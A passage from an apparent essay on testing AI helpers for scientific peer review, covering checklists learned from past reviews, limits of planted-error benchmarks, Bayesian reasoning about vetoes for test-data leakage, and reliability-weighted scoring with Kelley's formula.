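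Checklists can also be learned from reviewers' past criticisms. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, began with reviews from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same submissions. They estimated that one reviewer raises only about 6% of the issues that the whole pool of reviewers would raise. Only a third of one committee's points were also raised by the other. Of the points that could be checked against the submission, a model judged that the submission clearly refuted 18%.

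Their method splits old reviews into single claims, keeps those a reader could verify from the paper, and groups similar claims into checklist items. Choosing how broad to make the items is difficult because very narrow items almost never recur, while very broad ones apply to every paper. The method therefore measures how often two reviewers of the same paper raise the same item, subtracts how often reviewers of different papers do, and picks the list with the largest difference.

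| Items on the NeurIPS list | Same paper | Different papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.1% | 12.4% | 9.8 points |
| 100 | 16.2% | 6.1% | 10.2 points |
| 500 | 8.7% | 1.4% | 7.3 points |
| 6,000 | 2.0% | 0.1% | 1.8 points |

A model then answers the chosen questions for each new paper and shows the answers to every reviewer. This makes the reviewers' scores more alike, but it can also draw all of them away from problems that aren't on the list. For a committee's average score,

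expected squared error = variance + bias²

Suppose a checklist cuts the variance from 1 to 0.4 but shifts the average score by 0.5 points. The error falls to 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. With a shift of 0.8 points, the error would instead rise to 0.4 + 0.64 = 1.04, and the committee would have done better without the checklist.

In simulations with AI reviewers on 30 papers from each conference, the chosen checklist cut a three-reviewer committee's error by 58% for NeurIPS and 21% for ICLR. In a study with 20 people, the error in ranking papers fell from 0.48 to 0.22. But the simulations measured error against the average opinion of all suitable reviewers, not the truth. If most reviewers would overlook a data leak, a checklist could reduce this error by leading a committee to overlook it too. Liu and colleagues show that checklists can make reviews more consistent, but a test of rigor would still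 need papers whose methods experts had examined in detail.

### What known answers leave out

The main objection to all these tests is that an answer key contains only errors that somebody has found or planted. The mistakes that authors acknowledge are probably easier to notice than those nobody has found, and planted errors may be easier still. The errors in Litvak's first set were so obvious that the models caught nearly all of them, and the later versions needed deletions as well as false statements.

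A test on planted errors can also miss false alarms that occur on real papers. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that checks references and other details of a manuscript. The program caught 67 of 68 planted errors with no false alarms. But on 27 real papers, an AI judge rated 60% of its top findings as false and 14% as true. Many of the false alarms came from references without standard identifiers, which the planted test had not included.

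Litvak suggests correcting error counts for how hard each type of error is to find. If systems catch 10% of the planted errors of one type and report five such errors in real papers, those papers may contain about 50. The correction fails for errors that no system catches, and it assumes that the planted errors resemble the real ones.

Some criteria may have no correct answer. In the study by Kim and colleagues, pairs of experts agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time, but on how significant it was only 60% of the time. For novelty, whether an earlier paper contains the result is a factual question. Whether the remaining difference is large enough to matter is a judgment, as is a paper's importance. On these judgments, a committee can test whether a helper reflects its priorities, but not whether the helper is right.

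The objection weakens good results more than bad ones. If a check misses most planted errors, it can't guarantee that a paper is sound. A check that catches most of them still needs a trial on ordinary papers, with people verifying its flags.

### Setting weights and vetoes from error rates

For a veto, the important question is how likely a flaw is once a helper has reported it. In the running example, suppose that 20% of similar papers have leaked test data and that the error rates measured by Luo and colleagues apply. If the helper read only the paper, the chance of a leak after its warning is

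(0.2 × 0.47) / (0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × 0.56) = 17%

The warning is worthless, since the chance of a leak was already 20% without it. If the helper also read the code and logs, its warning would raise the chance to 49%. That is a good reason to investigate a paper but a poor reason to reject it automatically, because the same check would wrongly reject 22% of papers without a leak.

Suppose the committee counts how many test questions appear in the training data, and this count detects 90% of leaks with a false alarm rate of 1%. If the count's errors are independent of the helper's, a positive result raises the chance of a leak from 49% to 99%, and a negative one lowers it to 9%. The committee can therefore reject a paper based on the count, but it should use the helper's verdict only to decide when to run the count.

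Small tests can't establish that a check is this reliable. A check that raised no false alarms on the 30 unaltered papers Zubeldia and colleagues used could still wrongly flag almost 10% of sound papers. Until a larger test is available, a person should confirm each veto, especially those based on mathematical objections, since many of these were false. General objections were almost always true, but some pointed out typos, so they need a separate judgment of severity before they can justify rejecting a paper.

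The two goals may call for different models. On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their study, an AI judge rated 94% of GPT-5.4's points as correct, significant and well supported, but the model found only 27% of the good points that human reviewers made. Gemini 3.0 Pro found 38% of them, but only 53% of the points it made were rated good. Gemini would be more useful for finding possible flaws, and GPT-5.4 for raising objections that could count against a paper.

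For criteria without a veto, a less reliable score should move the total less. Testing researchers do this with Kelley's formula, which pulls each score toward the average:

adjusted score = average + reliability × (score − average)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between papers. Suppose the average score on every criterion is 5, and tests put reliability at 0.8 for validity, 0.3 for novelty and 0.6 for rigor. Multiplying each score's distance from 5 by the criterion's reliability changes the example paper's scores from 3, 9 and 8 to 3.4, 6.2 and 6.8, which average 5.47. A paper that scores 6 on everything, at the old cutoff, gets 5.8, 5.3 and 5.6, which average 5.57. The example paper was ahead by 6.67 to 6 but is now slightly behind, because much of its lead came from its score on novelty, the least reliable criterion.

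If the reliabilities of validity and novelty were swapped, the adjustment would help the example paper, because the formula would give less weight to the warning about the leak. Its adjusted average would be 6.47, against 5.57 for the other paper. When the validity score is unreliable, the committee therefore needs a better check, such as the count of overlapping questions, before it averages anything.
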